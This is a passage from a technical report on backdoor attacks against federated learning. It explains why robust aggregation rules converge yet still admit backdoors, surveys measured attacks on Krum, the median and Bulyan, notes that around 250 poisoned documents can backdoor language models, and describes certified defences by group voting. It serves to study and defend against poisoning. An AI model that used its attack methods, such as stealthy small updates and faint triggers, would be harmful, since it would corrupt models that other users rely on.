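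Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this idea into an exact condition. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on honest data. For linear classifiers with $d$ weights, trained on data that occupy only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. They prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if the capacity, counted over the triggers available to the attacker, is at least one. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share of the training set can be tiny. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction will very probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data look like.

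Manoj and Blum also show that capacity is zero for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, when the training data fill a whole convex region. Any change to the boundary then mislabels some honest inputs. Large neural networks seem much closer to the first case than to this one. However, Manoj and Blum assume pooled data and a learner that minimises training error. Their theorem shows that backdoored models with low loss on honest data exist, but not that training with a robust aggregation rule would reach one.

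Real features usually vary at least a little instead of being exactly zero. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analysed this case, again for pooled data, in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. Their attacker adds the same trigger vector to a random share of the inputs and relabels them. They call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks as fast with more data as a clean model's error does. For normally distributed data, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction in which clean data vary least. For the attack to succeed, even that trigger's length must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length works, which may explain why triggers too faint for people to see can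 succeed.

The experiments fit this account. In a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the pixel value of a square patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised the attack success rate from 87% to 99% without reducing accuracy on clean data. Three subtler attacks, including WaNet, which warps the image slightly, mostly changed dimensions in which clean data have low variance.

Neural networks with different parameters can have similarly low training loss. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) designed an attacker that trains for low loss on both ordinary data and its chosen inputs. They reasoned that this alone would not make its update resemble honest ones, because several local minima could have similar loss, so they added a penalty on the update's distance from the honest participants' average update.

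### How a small bias accumulates

Robust aggregation limits how far attackers can shift the result in one round, but the limit is proportional to the honest participants' spread and is almost never zero. Attackers can also push the same way every round. Suppose they shift the aggregated gradient by $b$ along a direction in which the honest loss has curvature $\lambda$. At a distance $v$ from the minimum, the honest gradient is $\lambda v$, and it pulls the model back. Training settles where the two balance:

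$$v = \frac{b}{\lambda}, \qquad \lVert\nabla F_H\rVert = b, \qquad F_H - F^* = \frac{b^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The gradient at that point is $b$ whatever the curvature, so a theorem that bounds the gradient holds equally in flat and steep directions. But the distance $b/\lambda$ grows without limit as the direction becomes flatter.

Flat directions also preserve damage after an attack has stopped. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, studied how the difference $\delta_t$ between the clean and the attacked model changes in rounds without attackers. If each participant takes one local step and the server averages the results, their estimate is

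$$\delta_t = \sum_i p_i\,(I - \eta H_i)\,\delta_{t-1},$$

where $p_i$ is participant $i$'s weight in the average and $H_i$ is its Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of its loss. Honest training shrinks the parts of $\delta$ that lie in curved directions. It leaves any part for which $H_i\delta = 0$ as it was. In their experiments on images of clothing, $H_i\delta$ was close to zero whenever an attack was effective, and more than 60% of the Hessian's entries were zero in most iterations. Their attacks targeted a few chosen inputs instead of a trigger, but the derivation does not depend on the attacker's goal.

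### A rare feature under the coordinate-wise median

The following example is original to this report. Participants fit a linear regression with ten ordinary features of standard deviation 1 and one rare feature of standard deviation $\tau = 0.01$. All the features are independent and have mean zero. In honest examples, the rare feature is tiny and practically never comes near 1. Its correct weight is 0. The residual, the part of the target that the features do not explain, has standard deviation 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Each participant sends the gradient over a batch of 100 examples, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of these gradients. 10% of the participants are malicious.

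Let $v$ be the weight on the rare feature. For an example with rare feature $z$ and residual $r$, the gradient with respect to $v$ is $z(zv - r)$. Its mean is $\tau^2 v$, and its standard deviation is about $\tau$ for one example and $\tau/10 = 0.001$ for a batch. The malicious participants send normal values for the other ten weights. For $v$ they all send a value below the median, say two standard deviations below the honest participants' average, and they would gain nothing by sending a more extreme one.

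Half of all participants must lie below the median. Since 10% are malicious and already there, the other 40% are honest, so the median falls at the 40/90 = 44.4th percentile of the honest values. In a normal distribution, this is 0.14 standard deviations below the average. The server therefore underestimates the gradient by $b = 0.14 \times 0.001 = 0.00014$ in every round, and $v$ rises until the honest pull balances the bias:

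$$\tau^2 v = 0.14\,\frac{\tau}{10} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{0.14}{10\,\tau} = 1.4.$$

The excess honest loss is $\tfrac12\tau^2v^2 \approx 0.0001$, on top of the 0.5 from the residuals. The honest gradient is only 0.00014, so training has converged by any ordinary test. But if the attacker sets the rare feature to 1 in an input, the prediction rises by 1.4. If the sign of the prediction determines the label, an honest prediction of −1 becomes +0.4 and the label flips.

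Because $\tau$ cancels in the formula for the excess loss, making the feature rarer increases the backdoor's effect without raising the honest loss. It also slows the drift, since the weight takes $1/(\eta\tau^2)$ rounds to cover about 63% of the distance at step size $\eta$. The table uses $\eta = 1$, the step size in the convergence theorem of *Fixing by Mixing* for a loss with this curvature.

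| $\tau$ | Final shift at feature value 1 | Excess honest loss | Rounds, $1/(\eta\tau^2)$ | Shift after 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 2,500 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.04 |

If training is short, the rarest feature is therefore not the attackers' best choice. After 3,000 rounds, the number Google ran for its Japanese keyboard model, a feature with $\tau$ of about 0.02 produces the largest shift. Flatness also slows the repair. If the attackers leave once the weight has reached 1.4 at $\tau = 0.01$, 74% of it remains after 3,000 honest rounds.

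In this version, the spread among honest participants comes from random batches, so the server could reduce it. Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ would lower the final shift from 1.4 to about 0.3. Suppose instead that each participant has only 100 examples and uses all of them in every round. The spread is the same size, but it now comes from lasting differences between the participants' data. The weight still settles near 1.4, and neither momentum nor larger batches help.

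If the feature is exactly zero in all honest data, however, every honest participant sends a gradient of exactly zero for that weight, so the median is zero and the attackers cannot move the weight. The same happens if most honest batches do not contain the feature, but the median then also prevents honest participants from learning anything about it. An attacker therefore does best against the median with a feature that is faint but always present.

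This protection depends on treating each weight separately. The geometric median, for instance, compares whole updates. If all the attackers push an unused weight in the same direction, the median moves that way by an amount that depends on how much the honest updates vary in the other weights. The honest loss is flat in that direction, so honest updates don't pull the weight back, and it drifts for as long as the attack continues. In a neural network, even a coordinate-wise rule gives less protection, because the response to a trigger usually depends on many weights that ordinary inputs also use.

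### Attackers who resemble unusual participants

Differences between honest participants leave room for a bias, and they can also make it impossible to tell which updates are malicious. Suppose ten phones in a hundred send updates that make "delicious" more likely after "pasta from Astoria is". The phones may belong to someone advertising a restaurant, or to ten people who live nearby and like the pasta. If the updates are identical in both cases, the server must produce the same model in both. Including the association lets an advertiser plant a backdoor, but leaving it out means ignoring what ten honest people typed.

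The lower bounds in the previous section rest on the same ambiguity. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, extend them by relaxing the assumption that honest gradients vary by at most $G^2$, which fails even for simple regression. If one participant's gradient is $w$ and another's is 0, their variance is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit. Their replacement lets the variance grow with the honest gradient, up to $G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla F_H\rVert^2$. No algorithm can then guarantee a bounded error unless

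$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The limit is a third of the participants when $B = 1$ and a sixth when $B = 2$. An honest majority is therefore not enough when participants' data differ in this way.

The ambiguity is less obvious with an artificial trigger. No honest participant would label stop signs bearing yellow squares as speed-limit signs, and anyone who saw the examples would notice the wrong labels. But in federated learning the server receives only model updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that honest participants' models overfit their small datasets and differ considerably from one another. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also lists telling malicious participants from "biased honest ones" among the main difficulties of detection.

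*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any rule that allows learning has to accept some updates, so a malicious update will pass if its deviation is small enough. Deviation here means the distance between the average honest and the average malicious update. The argument is informal, and an update that passes could be too weak to plant a backdoor by itself. In the regression example, however, each malicious value lies within the honest range and the effect comes from repetition, which suggests how the attack might still work.

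### When convergence does protect predictions

Under two further conditions, a small honest loss does keep predictions safe. The first is strong convexity, which means that the honest loss curves upwards by at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction. It then has a single minimum $w^*$, the model that the honest participants would eventually reach on their own. If training ends at a model $w$ whose honest loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, then

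$$\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert w-w^*\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\mu}}.$$

The second condition is a wide prediction margin. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the lead of the top label's score over the runner-up's on input $x$. Suppose that moving the parameters by a distance $\rho$ changes this lead by at most $K(x)\rho$. The label on $x$ is then the same for $w$ and $w^*$ if

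$$\Delta(x) > K(x)\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\mu}}.$$

This is a prediction certificate derived entirely from a convergence guarantee. The server can use the lead it measures on its own model because the argument works in both directions.

In the regression example, the certificate is very weak. The rare feature has the smallest curvature, $\mu = \tau^2 = 0.0001$, and $\varepsilon$ is also about 0.0001, so the parameters may have moved by up to 1.4. An ordinary input with ten features has length about 3.2. If the label is the sign of the prediction, the certificate covers such an input only when the prediction is at least 4.4 away from zero. The attack moves the prediction on that input by about 0.014, roughly 300 times less.

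Part of this weakness comes from applying the smallest curvature to every direction. For a linear model, a sharper bound uses each feature's own curvature $\lambda_j$, which is its variance in the honest data:

$$\lvert x\cdot(w-w^*)\rvert \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon\sum_j \frac{x_j^2}{\lambda_j}}.$$

For an ordinary input, each of the eleven terms in the sum is about 1, so the prediction can change by no more than about 0.05. If the attacker sets the rare feature to 1, that feature alone adds 10,000 to the sum, and the bound rises to 1.4. The attackers achieved exactly this change, so no proof can lower the bound for the triggered input. A small loss on honest data protects inputs that resemble that data, but the protection weakens as an input moves in directions that are rare in it.

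Nor can a better training algorithm reduce $\varepsilon$ to zero when honest data differ. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues prove that for strongly convex losses, no algorithm can guarantee

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

Substituting this into the distance formula shows that the guaranteed distance cannot be smaller than $\frac{G}{2\mu}\sqrt{f/(n-(2+B^2)f)}$. For ten attackers among a hundred participants and $B = 0$, that is about $0.18\,G/\mu$. Again, when $\mu$ is small, the guarantee is useful only for the widest margins.

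The trainer can add some curvature through weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared length of the parameter vector, which makes any convex loss strongly convex. In the example, a penalty with curvature 0.0005 would reduce the final shift from 1.4 to about 0.23, and no choice of $\tau$ would let the attackers exceed about 0.31. But if the rare feature really did matter, the same penalty would shrink its weight to a sixth of the correct value, so protecting against the attacker would again harm honest participants with rare information.

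A margin can also help a trainer who holds the data detect poisoning. Manoj and Blum consider clean data that a linear classifier can separate with margin $\gamma$, and triggers that move an input by at most $\gamma$. If the training set contains enough poisoned examples, no classifier with suitably bounded weights can fit all of it with the required margin, so the trainer can detect the contamination from the failure to fit. This requires perfectly separable clean data and a limit on the size of the trigger.

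The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex, and it has flat directions and many minima. Even the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which some theorems assume, allows many minima, and the one a model is close to may be backdoored. In the two-weight classifier above, the honest loss can be small whatever the value of $w_2$.

### What robust rules still achieve

Papers on backdoors give different reasons why the convergence guarantees do not cover them. The Byzantine attackers in the theorems want training to end in a useless model, whereas the attackers Bhagoji and colleagues study want an effective model that misclassifies a few chosen inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues add that the theorems' conditions on the loss do not generally hold for neural networks, so the guarantees for those networks are only empirical. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that Byzantine-tolerant rules aim to ensure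 convergence "but not integrity".

Cao and colleagues place the gap in the guarantees between the parameters and the predicted label. This gives Byzantine-tolerant methods too much credit, because for non-convex losses their convergence theorems do not even bound the distance between the final parameters and those of a clean model.

Robust rules can still make a backdoor much harder to plant. If the server in the regression example took a plain average, the attackers could move the rare weight by 1.4 in a single round by sending gradients of −14. Under the median, they need thousands of rounds and a tenth of the participants in each round. In a federation of millions of phones, where the server rarely selects the same phone twice, they would have to control about a tenth of all the phones.

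Sun and colleagues, whose own defence works on the participants' side, accept that server-side rules work in most regular settings. In their test with ten participants per round, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean became much less effective when five of the ten were malicious. The theorems require an honest majority, so this result does not contradict them. Bhagoji and colleagues report more telling attacks, which succeed against both Krum and the median with only one malicious participant in ten.

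The convergence theorems do not bound how much harder a rule makes an attack, which depends on the model, the data and the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that participants keep updating a federated model throughout its deployment, so an attacker may get many more rounds than the original training took. They also count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, because a security hole is dangerous even if someone later closes it.

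## Backdoors measured under Byzantine-tolerant aggregation

Experiments since 2018 mostly support the argument that a model can converge and still contain a backdoor. Byzantine-tolerant rules usually stop attackers who send a few huge updates, but often fail against those who send ordinary-looking updates over many rounds. The rules that resist backdoors best tend to reduce accuracy even when there is no attack.

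### Attacks with large updates

Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single round of training under plain averaging. In their attack, called model replacement, one participant sends an update large enough to turn the average into the attacker's own model. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on next-word prediction for Reddit posts, backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. On CIFAR-10, model replacement by attackers controlling 1% of participants worked as well as data poisoning by attackers controlling 20%.

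A robust rule should stop this, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the coordinate-wise median does, but they object that it lowers the model's accuracy. Without any attack, their word-prediction model reached 16.2% accuracy when trained with the median and 19.3% with averaging. Accuracy on this task tops out at about 20%, and the median gave roughly a sixth fewer correct predictions than averaging.

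Later measurements also show that large updates are easier to defend against. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested many attacks and defences under common settings. One attack used a pixel trigger and sent scaled-up updates in a single round. Under averaging, it succeeded 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. The trimmed mean cut these rates to 0.8% and 0.5%, and norm clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, cut them to 0.0% and 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 49.8% of the time under the median and 75.8% under Krum. Krum did badly because its score favours updates that are close together, and the scaled malicious updates were closer to one another than the honest ones were.

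These figures support Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), who questioned how dangerous model replacement is. Their main finding, according to *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), was that norm clipping and a little added noise largely stop the attack. Neither measure requires the server to inspect individual updates, so both work with secure aggregation.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues got a less encouraging result with the same two measures. Their attackers knew the clipping limit, because the server sends it to everyone, and kept their updates just within it. The attack remained effective when 50 of the 1,000 participants in each round were malicious. Clipping blocked five of the ten trigger sentences, which needed a larger update than the limit allowed. Settings strict enough to stop the rest greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

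### Updates that look ordinary

Krum outputs one participant's update unchanged, so an attacker doesn't need a large update, only one that Krum will select. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates in word prediction are widely scattered, so a malicious update near the current model has more close neighbours than most honest updates do. In an experiment with 1,000 participants in one round, Krum selected the backdoored model with high probability even though only a tiny fraction of the participants were attackers.

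Bhagoji and colleagues tested a harder case for the attacker, with ten participants whose data all came from the same distribution, so that a malicious update should stand out. One malicious participant tried to make the model label a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Krum selected this participant's update in 26 of 40 rounds. Under the coordinate-wise median, the model gave the wrong label with a confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. Training stopped at 91% accuracy or after 40 rounds, so the median run, which ended after 14, presumably reached 91%. However, the attack targeted a single image without a trigger, and a model can memorise one image more easily than it can learn to respond to a pattern wherever it appears.

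In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) pointed out that defences of the time assumed an attacker must change some parameters a great deal to do harm. Small changes to many parameters are enough if the malicious participants agree on them and repeat them every round. The attackers can use their own data to estimate the spread of the honest values, and they keep each malicious value within it. With 20% of participants malicious, Baruch and colleagues report backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images with no loss of accuracy. They used the same malicious updates against the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, so the attackers did not need to know which rule the server ran.

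Such attackers can move a median much further when there are more of them. In the previous section's regression example, 10% of participants could shift it by 0.14 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues calculate a shift of 1.75 standard deviations for 24 malicious participants out of 50, but their formula treats all 50 as honest when it estimates how many honest values lie further out. Counting only the 26 honest participants gives about 1.4, still ten times the shift in the regression example.

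Bulyan should be the hardest of these rules to defeat, since it combines a test on whole updates with a trimmed average of each parameter. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, attacked it in a federation of 20 participants, training on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Their malicious updates changed few of the weights that matter for ordinary images, and the attackers adapted the trigger to the model as it trained. They set Bulyan to tolerate four malicious participants, the most that its condition $n \ge 4f+3$ allows for $n = 20$. The table gives their results after 100 rounds.

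| Malicious participants | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 66.3% | 10.4% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| 4 of 20 | 63.3% | 61.2% | 25.7% | 92.5% |
| 6 of 20 | 61.0% | 80.9% | 22.7% | 100.0% |
| 8 of 20 | 56.8% | 88.9% | 19.0% | 100.0% |

With two attackers, the CIFAR-10 attack barely beat chance, which is 10% for ten classes. On Tiny-ImageNet chance is 0.5%, so a success rate of 10% means the backdoor had begun to work. The row for four attackers matters most because the backdoor still worked on most triggered images even though every condition that Bulyan's theorem places on the number of participants was met.

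Bulyan also lowered accuracy when there was no attack, reaching 61.0% on CIFAR-10 and 28.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 71.7% and 37.8% for averaging. The attacked CIFAR-10 model with two malicious participants was more accurate than the unattacked one, so differences of a few points between these runs mean little. Fang and Chen still recommend Bulyan to practitioners who can accept the lost accuracy. Two older attacks failed against it on Tiny-ImageNet, and Fang and Chen's own attack needed more rounds to break Bulyan than to break other defences.

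### Rare inputs and unusual participants

Wang and colleagues used edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify natural inputs that are rare in the honest data but that an honest model would normally get right. Their CIFAR-10 backdoor was meant to make the model label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Their sentiment-analysis backdoor was meant to make it label favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

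In both tasks, one malicious participant joined nine honest ones in every tenth round and so supplied 1% of all updates. An attacker that kept its model within a chosen distance of the current one got past Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and norm clipping. Krum strengthened the attack, because it could discard the honest updates and keep the backdoored one. An attacker that could only poison its data got past norm clipping and the geometric median, but Krum stopped it in both tasks and Multi-Krum stopped it in the image task.

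Two further experiments by Wang and colleagues fit the theory in the previous section. The attack weakened when some honest participants were given correctly labelled edge-case examples, although it remained fairly strong when honest participants held half of these examples. The backdoor was also easier to plant in wider neural networks, as one would expect if backdoors use spare capacity, but narrower networks were less accurate on the main task.

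The same team measured how Krum affects honest participants with unusual data. They gave correctly or incorrectly labelled images of Southwest planes to ten honest participants and the attacker, and recorded whose updates Krum used. Krum never used an update from any of these eleven participants.

In another test, one of 91 honest participants held 588 photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW, with correct labels. Krum rejected that participant along with the attacker. The backdoor stayed weak, but the finished model could not recognise the WOW planes. Adding noise to the model also suppressed the backdoor, but reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on planes in general. Failing to distinguish attackers from unusual participants therefore does measurable harm to participants whose data the others lack.

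### Many attacks under common conditions

Papers on attacks and defences differ in how many participants they use, how unevenly they divide the data and when the attackers take part, which makes their results hard to compare. BackFed standardises these choices. In its main tests, 10% of participants are malicious and the server draws participants at random. The attack starts after the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. On CIFAR-10 the server draws 10 of 100 participants per round, so honest participants are in the majority in more than 99.9% of rounds. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, has 3,550 participants, each corresponding to a real writer, and the server draws 30 per round.

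The table shows the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. "Pattern" means a fixed pixel trigger, and the last column gives main-task accuracy after training from scratch with each rule and no attackers.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, pattern | CIFAR-10, edge case | FEMNIST, pattern | FEMNIST, edge case | FEMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
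| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 26.4% | 88.5% | 54.1% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 54.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 85.6% | 93.0% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

The geometric median and the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging in all four tests. Step size may partly explain this. Dao and colleagues set the server's step to 0.1 for methods that have one, and they found that small steps slow both the planting and the forgetting of a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the pixel backdoor lasted 263 rounds after the attack ended under averaging but only 20 under the trimmed mean, as expected if averaging took smaller steps. Even so, the table shows no evidence that these two rules protect against patient attackers.

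Dao and colleagues call Krum reliable against attacks spread over many rounds, but their figures support this only for attacks that use fixed patterns. On FEMNIST, the edge-case attack succeeded 96.5% of the time under Krum. They also tested Multi-Krum as a detector and gave it the true number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server knows. It caught 83% of the malicious updates in the pattern attack on CIFAR-10, but only 26% in the pattern attack on FEMNIST and 2% in the edge-case attack on FEMNIST. Participants differ naturally in FEMNIST because they are different writers, but in CIFAR-10 they differ only because the experimenters divided the images unevenly.

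The robust learning rate, which Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel proposed in 2020, has the lowest attack success rates overall. For each parameter, the server counts how many updates point up and how many point down. If the majority is too small, the server moves that parameter in the opposite direction to the average. On FEMNIST this stopped both attacks in the table, but accuracy without an attack fell from 74.8% to 27.9%. On CIFAR-10 the average success rates were low, but each of the two attacks reached 100% in at least one round. Fang and Chen broke the rule easily, because their attack alters so few weights that the vote hardly changes. In their tests, the rule lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points.

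BackFed's strongest attack, IBA, fits the trigger to the model instead of using a fixed pattern. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% under every rule in the table except the robust learning rate, where it was 60.8%. These figures overstate the effect of the planted backdoor. The optimised trigger already made the model misclassify up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious training, so much of its effect is that of an adversarial example, which no defence of the aggregation step can remove.

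Attack papers have overstated their results too. In one well-known attack, each malicious participant plants only a fragment of the trigger. Dao and colleagues found that the published results depended on all the attackers taking part at the same time. When participants were selected at random, the attack's success rate on FEMNIST was 0.2%, even under plain averaging. Another team tested its backdoor on the examples used to train it.

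Evidence for defences is weak in a similar way. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, both federated and not. More than 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and almost none had been tested against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. When Abad and colleagues re-ran selected defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. A low attack success rate in a table like the one above therefore shows only that a rule stopped the attacks tested, and an attacker who studies the rule may do better.

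### Backdoor leakage in long training

Most experiments run for only a few hundred rounds, but over longer training the few malicious updates that a defence misses can add up. The 2022 work on shadow learning, a defence designed for continuous training, named this effect "backdoor leakage".

A short test can miss a backdoor that builds up slowly. Suppose one malicious update arrives in every round, the defence misses 5% of them, and honest training erases 0.1% of the accumulated effect per round. The model carries the effect of 4.8 malicious updates after 100 rounds and 32 after 1,000. In the long run the total approaches 50, where erasure offsets the updates that the defence misses. If the backdoor needs the effect of 20 updates to change a label, the defence appears to work for about 500 rounds and then fails. Halving the miss rate to 2.5% would halve the final level to 25, which is still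 above the 20 needed.

Backdoors build up similarly in experiments. With four attackers against Bulyan, Fang and Chen recorded success rates that rose from 37% after 50 rounds to 61% after 100 on CIFAR-10, and from 40% to 93% on Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues varied how often they attacked, from every round to once every hundred rounds. Less frequent attacks took longer but still gradually planted the backdoor if training ran long enough.

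Shadow learning trains two models side by side. One trains without a defence, to do well on the main task. The other filters out suspicious participants and stops training early, before much of the backdoor gets past the filter. Stopping early helps only if the second model can learn what it needs by then, which is harder when the data keep changing.

### Language models and a fixed number of poisoned documents

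BackFed also includes federated language models, all with fewer than 20 million parameters. Dao and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a small transformer, to judge the sentiment of tweets, and attacked it for 200 rounds with 10% of participants malicious. The attackers used model replacement, with a trigger sentence at the start of the tweet. The attack's success rate stayed above 95% during those rounds and for the 200 rounds after them. Results were similar for a next-word predictor for Reddit posts.

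Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (2025) poisoned the training documents of larger language models. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of several sizes, even though the bigger ones trained on far more clean text. 250 documents make up 0.025% of a corpus of a million and 0.000025% of a corpus of a billion.

If 250 poisoned documents are always enough to plant a backdoor, the fraction of poisoned documents that ordinary training can withstand falls towards zero as the corpus grows. A guarantee that predictions are safe while less than 0.1% of documents are poisoned would have to hold against almost a million poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion. No guarantee stated as a fixed fraction can then be true of ordinary training, so a provable defence must either change how training works or state its limit as a number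 of documents or participants. Manoj and Blum's earlier theorem suggested the same, since the number of poisoned examples in it does not depend on the number of clean ones.

The finding comes from training on pooled documents and may not carry over to federated averaging, where a participant's influence depends on its share of the round. More honest participants therefore dilute an attack. Under a median, the shift that attackers can cause also depends on their fraction. Google's newer keyboard system is a closer match because it trains on uploaded examples. For its Japanese model, 250 poisoned uploads would be 0.0014% of the 17.8 million total. The noise the system adds for privacy should raise the number of poisoned uploads an attacker needs.

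## Majority votes among models trained on separate groups of participants

The server can limit the influence of a few malicious participants by dividing all participants into groups and training a separate model with each group. To classify an input, it runs every model and returns the label with the most votes. If each participant belongs to only one group, ten malicious participants can corrupt at most ten models, whatever they send. A wide enough lead in the vote then proves that they did not decide the label. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the loss, the data or the type of attack, and it limits the number of malicious participants rather than their fraction.

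### From poisoned examples to malicious participants

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the method for a single trainer who holds all the data. The trainer assigns each example to one of $N$ parts using a hash, a number computed from that example alone, and then trains one classifier on each part. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. Adding or removing an example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, so it can change up to two votes.

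On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or removed training images. They certified the same share against 20 such changes for German traffic signs and only nine for CIFAR-10. Harder tasks need more data per model, which leaves fewer models to vote.

Jia and colleagues (2020) instead trained the models on random subsamples, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes. This is a version of bagging, an older technique for improving accuracy. One example can influence several models, and the certificates hold only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report that this method's median certificate was also smaller than theirs on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

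Neither certificate applies to federated learning, because the server never sees the examples and so cannot hash them. Even if it could, a malicious participant may poison all its examples. If MNIST's 60,000 training images are split evenly among 1,000 participants, each has 60, and a hash could put them in 60 different parts. One participant could then change 60 votes, or more if it invented extra examples.

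Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, avoided both problems by grouping participants instead of examples. Their method, Ensemble FL, draws the groups at random. FLCert (Cao et al., 2022) added a version with disjoint groups and a simpler proof.

### Why a lead above 2f is enough

In the disjoint version, FLCert-D, the server assigns each participant to one of $N$ groups by hashing their user ID. Participants cannot change their IDs after registering, so they cannot move to another group. Let $v_y$ be the number of models that vote for label $y$ on some input.

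Compare a training run in which everyone is honest with one in which $f$ participants are malicious. At least $N-f$ groups have no malicious members. Those groups have the same members and data in both runs, so if the server fixes the random seeds, they produce identical models and identical votes. The remaining models, of which there are at most $f$, may vote for anything. The worst case for the leading label $y$ is that all of them would have voted for $y$ and now vote for the runner-up $z$. The new counts then satisfy

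$$v'_y \ge v_y - f,\qquad v'_z \le v_z + f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v'_y - v'_z \ge v_y - v_z - 2f.$$

A lead above $2f$ therefore survives. No other label can overtake $y$ either, since none started with more votes than $z$.

A lead of exactly $2f$ can end in a tie. FLCert-D gives ties to the label with the smaller index, because a random choice would make the guarantee uncertain. The largest number of malicious participants it can certify is then

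$$f^* = \left\lfloor \frac{v_y - v_z - \mathbb{1}[z<y]}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[z<y]$ is 1 if the runner-up has the smaller index and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose 360 of 500 models label an image as a 7, 90 label it as a 1, and the rest choose other digits. The 7 leads by 270 votes. With 134 malicious participants, the vote is at worst 226 to 224, and the 7 still wins. With 135, the vote can be tied at 225 each, and the 1 wins the tie, so $f^* = 134$. If the runner-up were a 9, the 7 would win that tie and $f^*$ would be 135.

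The proof allows each group to train its model in any way, but requires that nothing pass between groups. If every group started from a model trained by all participants, one malicious participant could influence every vote. The worst case, in which one malicious participant controls its group's vote, is realistic because a single participant can control a plain average.

### Randomly drawn groups

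Ensemble FL draws groups of $k$ participants at random, and so does FLCert-P, the other version of FLCert. A participant can then belong to several groups. Of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, $\binom{n-f}{k}$ have no malicious members. Let $p_y$ and $p_z$ be the shares of all possible groups whose models vote for the top label and the runner-up. If every group with a malicious member switches from $y$ to $z$, the label still survives as long as

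$$p_y - p_z > 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-f}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right).$$

In the 2021 paper, Cao and colleagues applied this to a dataset of phone sensor readings from 30 people, used to recognise activities such as walking or sitting. With $k=2$ there are only 435 possible groups, so they trained a model for each. Even a unanimous vote can be certified only if more than half of these groups are free of malicious participants. With eight malicious participants, 231 groups are free of them (53%). With nine, only 210 are (48%), and the certified accuracy reached zero.

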